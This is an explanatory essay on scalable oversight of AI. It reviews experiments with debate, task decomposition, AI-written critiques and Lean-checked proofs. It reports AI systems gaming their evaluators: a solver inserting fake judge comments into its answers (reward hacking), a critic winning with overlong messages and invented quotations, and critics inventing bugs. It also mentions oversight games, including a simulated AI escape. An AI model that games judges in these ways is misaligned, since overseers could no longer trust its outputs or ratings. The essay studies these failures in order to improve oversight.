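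Debate helped Carro and colleagues' AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges could probably already recall many of the facts, so a debate could confuse them more than inform them. Gemma's drop also suggests that a judge can be too weak to use the arguments it gets.

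### Training against a critic

The AI debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

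Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked its answers against the known solutions. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. They need a method that doesn't ruin the model if they train for too long.

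Debate worked this well only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's messages. In early runs without a word limit, the messages grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. It must therefore have been defeating correct solutions too, which means debate created false negatives. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors, and the errors in complex answers often take the longest to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way, and they mention a concurrent study in which a critic learned to win with spurious objections.

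They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and keeping its answers under 50 words, which made it unlikely to be able to solve the problems itself. Even with a critique to read, this judge was much easier to exploit than the normal judge. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Although the critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations, the judge examined the mathematics more closely when it saw a reply.

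Maths problems with a single final answer are also an easier case than the tasks developers most need debate for. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of writing code that passes its tests and is also easy to maintain. There is no answer key for how easy code is to maintain, and the debaters may have no evidence that settles the question.

### Rescuing good answers or exposing bad ones

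So far, debate has mainly reduced how often judges approve bad answers. In the three pairings where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, it cut false positives by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false negatives, where judges reject good answers, stayed roughly the same. If raters mark down good answers that they can't follow, debate would have to reduce false negatives to correct this.

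The earlier example of four kinds of prime-number program shows how different the two effects would be. After training, 2% of the programs were complex and correct, and 5% had faults that raters miss. If debate lowers approval of the programs with missed faults from 95% to 85% and changes nothing else, their share falls to 2%, and the share of complex and correct programs stays at 2%. If debate instead raises approval of the complex and correct programs from 50% to 90%, they become 49% of the output.

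There are signs that the second effect is possible. On the puzzles, hearing the proposer explain its answer helped judges recognize correct answers, although it also led them to approve more wrong ones. The critic then reduced the wrong approvals. The flat rate of false negatives in the comparison with consultancy therefore leaves out the correct answers that the explanation had already helped judges accept. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge most like the raters in the guess, because it tended to reject correct answers when it saw them without any argument. The largest change in its verdicts was toward accepting correct answers.

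A model that undervalues correct answers to puzzles still only loosely resembles a person who dislikes complexity. Elasky and colleagues did not sort the answers by how hard they were to follow, so it is unclear whether the correct answers that the judges still rejected were the complex ones.

The rewards in debate also favour exposing bad answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, whatever its instructions. A critic trained this way can't be relied on to tell a puzzled judge that a solution is right, so the solver has to make that case itself.

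Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict on a solution. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. The difficulty was therefore in getting the truth across to the judge, and debaters would face the same difficulty if the truth depended on an argument that the judge couldn't follow.

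Debaters thus have an incentive to make points that the judge can follow, much as a policy trained on ratings has an incentive to give simpler answers. Often this does no harm. For example, a number that makes a program fail is both easy to check and decisive. It does harm when the decisive point is hard to follow and an easy but misleading one is available. The late-stage critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment made both decisive and misleading points. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, which usually didn't.

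It is unknown whether this pull changes the answers themselves. A solver can't improve its chances by switching to a simpler problem, and when a maths problem has one right answer, the solver can simplify only its method. Kenton and colleagues did not measure whether the methods became simpler, but their solver kept taking shortcuts until the end of training. A request for a prime-number program would be a better test, because correct programs can vary widely in complexity. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research may produce solutions that rest on arguments people can't evaluate, and that training will concentrate the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Debate addresses the second danger more directly than the first.

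### As the gap between AI and judge grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how the success of oversight depends on how much stronger the overseen system is than its overseer. They had AI models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

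"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also estimates the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance would all succeed only 51% of the time. When the strongest model was 400 points above the trusted one in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. All four chances were lower when the gap was larger.

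Debate's lead may partly be due to the game's format, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. Engels and colleagues also measured general ability from Chatbot Arena votes, so their scale may include the biases of human raters.

The most hopeful finding is that in most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that held for stronger systems, improving the judge would be enough to keep up with better debaters. But the debaters were general-purpose models told to debate, and none had practised against the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, practice was enough for an unrestricted critic to win almost every time.

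## Experiments with splitting the task and with critiques

Debate narrows a dispute to one point that the judge can check, while in decomposition people check all the points. A person or an AI system splits a question or an answer into parts, and keeps splitting those where necessary until a rater can judge each one. The developer then combines the raters' judgements into a verdict on the whole. For example, a rater who can't follow a Miller–Rabin program may still be able to tell whether one line halves a number correctly.

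AI critiques are a lighter kind of help. A second AI system points out possible faults in an answer, and the rater still judges the whole answer herself. A critique resembles the opening message of a debate, which gave AI judges almost all the benefit of debate.

### Combining many small judgements

Suppose a program has 20 parts, a rater judges each part correctly 95% of the time, and her errors are independent. She judges all 20 parts correctly about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the developer approves a program only when she passes every part, the developer rejects about 64% of correct programs. A program with one faulty part gets approved only if she misses that fault and passes the other 19 parts, which happens about 2% of the time.

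This rule penalizes complexity even if the rater has nothing against it. A correct program with five parts passes 77% of the time, so it would usually beat an equally correct program with 20. Taking the majority verdict of several raters on each part reduces the problem, because the verdict is wrong only if most of them make the same mistake.

| Raters per part | Correct 5-part program passes | Correct 20-part program passes |
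|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 3 | 96% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |
| Any number, if all raters misjudge the same 4% of parts | At most 82% | At most 44% |

In the last row, shared errors cancel the benefit. A shared weakness in an area such as modular arithmetic could do even more damage by making every correct Miller–Rabin program fail.

Developers can look for judges who make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of people and AI models to thousands of questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, while the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41. Adding a person to an AI judge therefore helps more than adding a second AI judge, at least in this pairing.

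Judges can also divide the work by field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for example, may know only that a patient's problem isn't the heart. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI system's wrong answers will then match the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if 10% of its answers match, about 30% are wrong. Experts who couldn't answer the questions themselves can help estimate a system's accuracy this way, though ruling out one option rarely settles whether a particular answer is right.

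### Books in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early large experiment with decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

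Raters compared two summaries of the same passage or of the same group of lower-level summaries. They never had to read the whole book, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next. Raters at the higher steps couldn't catch mistakes made at lower ones, since they compared each summary only with the summaries it was based on.

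### Programs in pieces

Splitting has helped programmers much more. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked 30 programmers to repair faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written to competition problems. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international contests. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. For some of the repairs, an AI model had first rewritten the solution as a set of simpler functions, each with a stated job. The researchers compared the outputs of the original and rewritten programs to check that the rewriting hadn't changed what the program did.

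| Programmers | Programs fully repaired, original version | Programs fully repaired, split version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

With the split version, non-experts did about as well as experts working on the original. Their programs also reached an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. Most of the benefit came on hard problems.

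This is good evidence that people can handle a complex answer better when someone reorganizes it without changing its content. But the non-experts were competent programmers, and the researchers did not test the subtle errors people tend to overlook. The participants were also repairing programs, not deciding whether to approve them.

In the same study, the researchers showed people two ways of splitting a program and asked which would be more helpful, without having them do the repair. The participants picked the one that had helped more only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples from earlier repairs. A developer who trained a model to split programs the way raters like would therefore learn little about what helps them. It would be better to measure how well they do with each version.

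### Raters without special expertise

Newer studies with hundreds of online participants have found smaller and less consistent gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini took the questions where it had the least confidence and split each into about nine subtasks. It passed the subtasks where it had low confidence to people, then combined all the answers.

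Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. These figures are rough because each of the eight datasets supplied only about 15 of the 122 test questions. The science result may still reflect a real limit, since the parts of a graduate-level question can also require graduate-level knowledge.

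Shi and colleagues tested a similar method on 3,957 questions. Their 416 raters had no expert knowledge, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the group's verdict. Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, but raters could change them.

| Questions | Raters' accuracy, working alone | Raters' accuracy, with subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
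| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the questions that Gemini got right, raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points. So raters agreed with Gemini more often, whether or not it was right. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters had little to do except review its answers. Raters also became worse at recognizing unsafe plans for AI agents when the plans were detailed, and their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. The researchers caution that the help may not explain all the differences between the conditions.

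If raters reject good answers that they can't follow, this kind of help could lead them to approve some of those answers. But it would do so by making raters more trusting, so they would approve more bad answers too. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. A developer could similarly give raters the subtasks and relevant evidence but hide the AI's answers until the raters have given their own.

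### Critiques that help raters find faults

Critiques leave the answer whole and direct the rater to places where it may be wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI team asked people to find faults in short summaries, with or without a list of AI-written critiques. People with the list found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

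A longer list of faults could mean that people were accepting bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote those summaries judged 73% of the raters' criticisms valid without critiques and 71% with them, so the extra faults were mostly real.

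Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on code from its own training process. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The researchers then knew of at least one bug in each program, so they could train a critic, CriticGPT, to find it. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

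Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete reviews than contractors without it. The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have believed a mistaken critique.

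A critique can supply evidence that people don't think to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than others. A critic that names an input on which the program fails would give such people the test they are missing.

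### Invented faults and harder answers

CriticGPT's critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors' own reviews. Contractors who worked with it often removed its comments, and their reviews had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's alone but more than those of people working without it. McAleese and colleagues could reduce invented bugs by making CriticGPT more cautious, but then it missed more real ones.

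Critics that invent faults could create a new penalty on complexity. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 1% of correct lines. A correct program of 20 lines then has an 18% chance of at least one false objection, and a correct program of 200 lines has an 87% chance. A rater who trusts the critic would reject most of the long programs. She can rule out an invented bug by running the program on an input the critic names, but she can't test a vague claim about number theory this way.

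Critiques may themselves be hard to judge. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques of the same answers, and pairs of students agreed on the better critique only 58.5% to 63% of the time. They agreed 73.5% to 79.5% of the time when they compared the answers revised using those critiques. Developers might therefore get more reliable judgements by asking raters to compare revised answers, if the raters can follow them.

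A critique can also lead raters who would have made different mistakes to make the same one. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are far too few to establish an effect. But if a critique does make ratings more alike, adding more raters who have read it will do little to correct its mistakes.

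As AI systems improve, their faults become harder to point out. Saunders and colleagues tested models of five levels of ability. People found nothing to criticize in more than 30% of the strongest models' answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. This must be partly because the stronger models made fewer mistakes. But even among answers that people had faulted, the same critic gave helpful critiques less often when the answer came from a stronger model.

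Critics improved even faster, so stronger models were still better at criticizing their own answers than weaker models were at criticizing theirs. This is encouraging, but the models had learned by imitating people's answers and critiques, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique. They also found signs that models could recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this problem was not clearly smaller in larger models.

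Both teams trained their critics to look for faults. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, critiques lowered the average rating of the AI's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Lowering ratings is useful when raters are too generous, but neither experiment tested whether an AI's comments can help raters accept a good answer that confuses them.

### When the merit lies in the whole

The main objection to decomposition is that people can miss some qualities of the whole when they judge its parts separately. In chess, a queen sacrifice that forces a win five moves later looks like a blunder to someone who sees only that move. In T.S. Eliot's poem about the readers of a newspaper, a person could check the grammar of each line without learning why Eliot compares the readers to a field of corn. No single line of a Miller–Rabin program shows that testing with twelve primes is enough.

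Suppose each half of a program can measure distances in metres or feet, and the program works only if both halves use the same unit. A rater who sees one half has no reason to prefer either unit, because each is right half the time. However carefully she judges each half, the developer can't learn from her marks whether the program works. Asking a rater whether the halves fit together solves this case, but a program with 20 parts has 190 pairs to check, and some qualities depend on more than two parts.

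Wu and colleagues had this problem with their summaries, which often read like lists of events. They note that a novel can show love or resentment through many small details that together form a major theme, though each is too minor to appear in a chapter summary. The model also made mistakes because it saw too little of the book at once. For example, it reported a marriage proposal when someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for the heroine's hand for a dance.

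In Xu and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini sometimes split up the topic of the conversation instead of that question. It turned one conversation into a series of subtasks about gardening advice, none of which covered the AI's behaviour, so even perfect answers would not have exposed a deceptive AI.

The objection is strongest when each rater sees only one part. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one person saw all the parts together, and the split could make a fault in the overall design easier to see. One program was supposed to solve a puzzle about doors that affected each other, but it handled each door separately. After the AI split the program up, a reader could see this mistake from the function names. Developers can also split a task by question instead of by position. To judge a summary of *Pride and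 Prejudice*, a rater could read passages from across the book that bear on how the heroine's opinion of Mr Darcy changes. This would help only with themes that someone already knows to ask about.

### Parts that experts disagree about

Some parts of a task remain hard to judge however far people split it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, gives the example of deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One subtask might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that question. Experts can disagree about this even if they all understand the experiment, and a mistake could invalidate the final conclusion.

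The paper replies that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How often this is true of such research is an open question. Even when it is true, decomposition may not help, because errors add up. Suppose a person would judge the whole correctly 60% of the time. If she splits it into 20 parts and has to get every one right, she needs to judge each part correctly about 97.5% of the time to do as well. If she judged each part correctly 95% of the time, the parts would be much easier than the whole, but she would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The requirement is less strict for arguments that can survive a few mistakes.

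The answers also need to be combined correctly. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that all suggest an AI system is safe but share an unproven assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose each study has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten studies are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 10%. People could judge each study well and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

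### Machine-checked proofs

Splitting a task works best when each part is simple enough for a computer to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can then check them all. Because the program applies the rules reliably, a million-step proof is as trustworthy as a ten-step one, and raters don't have to follow the proof themselves.

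Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that in October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI used this method to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that even the best method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. The disproof means that for any such δ, however small, there is a method that needs fewer steps on large problems.

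OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof along with the paper. In "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Normally, someone who prefers a simpler proof may be rejecting the complicated one because she can't check it. Here a computer had already checked the complicated proof, so people could prefer a simpler one without risk of rejecting a correct result.

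People still have to read the statement that the computer checked, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, an article about the same result. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a reader must check that the Lean definitions of 3-SAT and of a computing step match the usual ones. If the definition of a step allowed unlimited work, the theorem would be trivial, but Lean would still accept its proof.

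This kind of reading takes expertise, but much less of it than following the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of proof. The details of the statements can matter. A mathematician quoted on the site skybrian-links looked at a Lean version of an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and it proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem in number theory, but did not prove the theorem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was also narrower than the announcement had suggested.

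A rater could use the same approach for the Miller–Rabin program. The statement to prove might be that, for every whole number of up to 20 digits, the program answers "prime" exactly when the number is prime. Anyone who remembers what a prime is can understand this, but the rater would need help confirming that the Lean version means the same thing and describes the program she will run. A proof would then show that the program is correct, but not that its code is easy to maintain.
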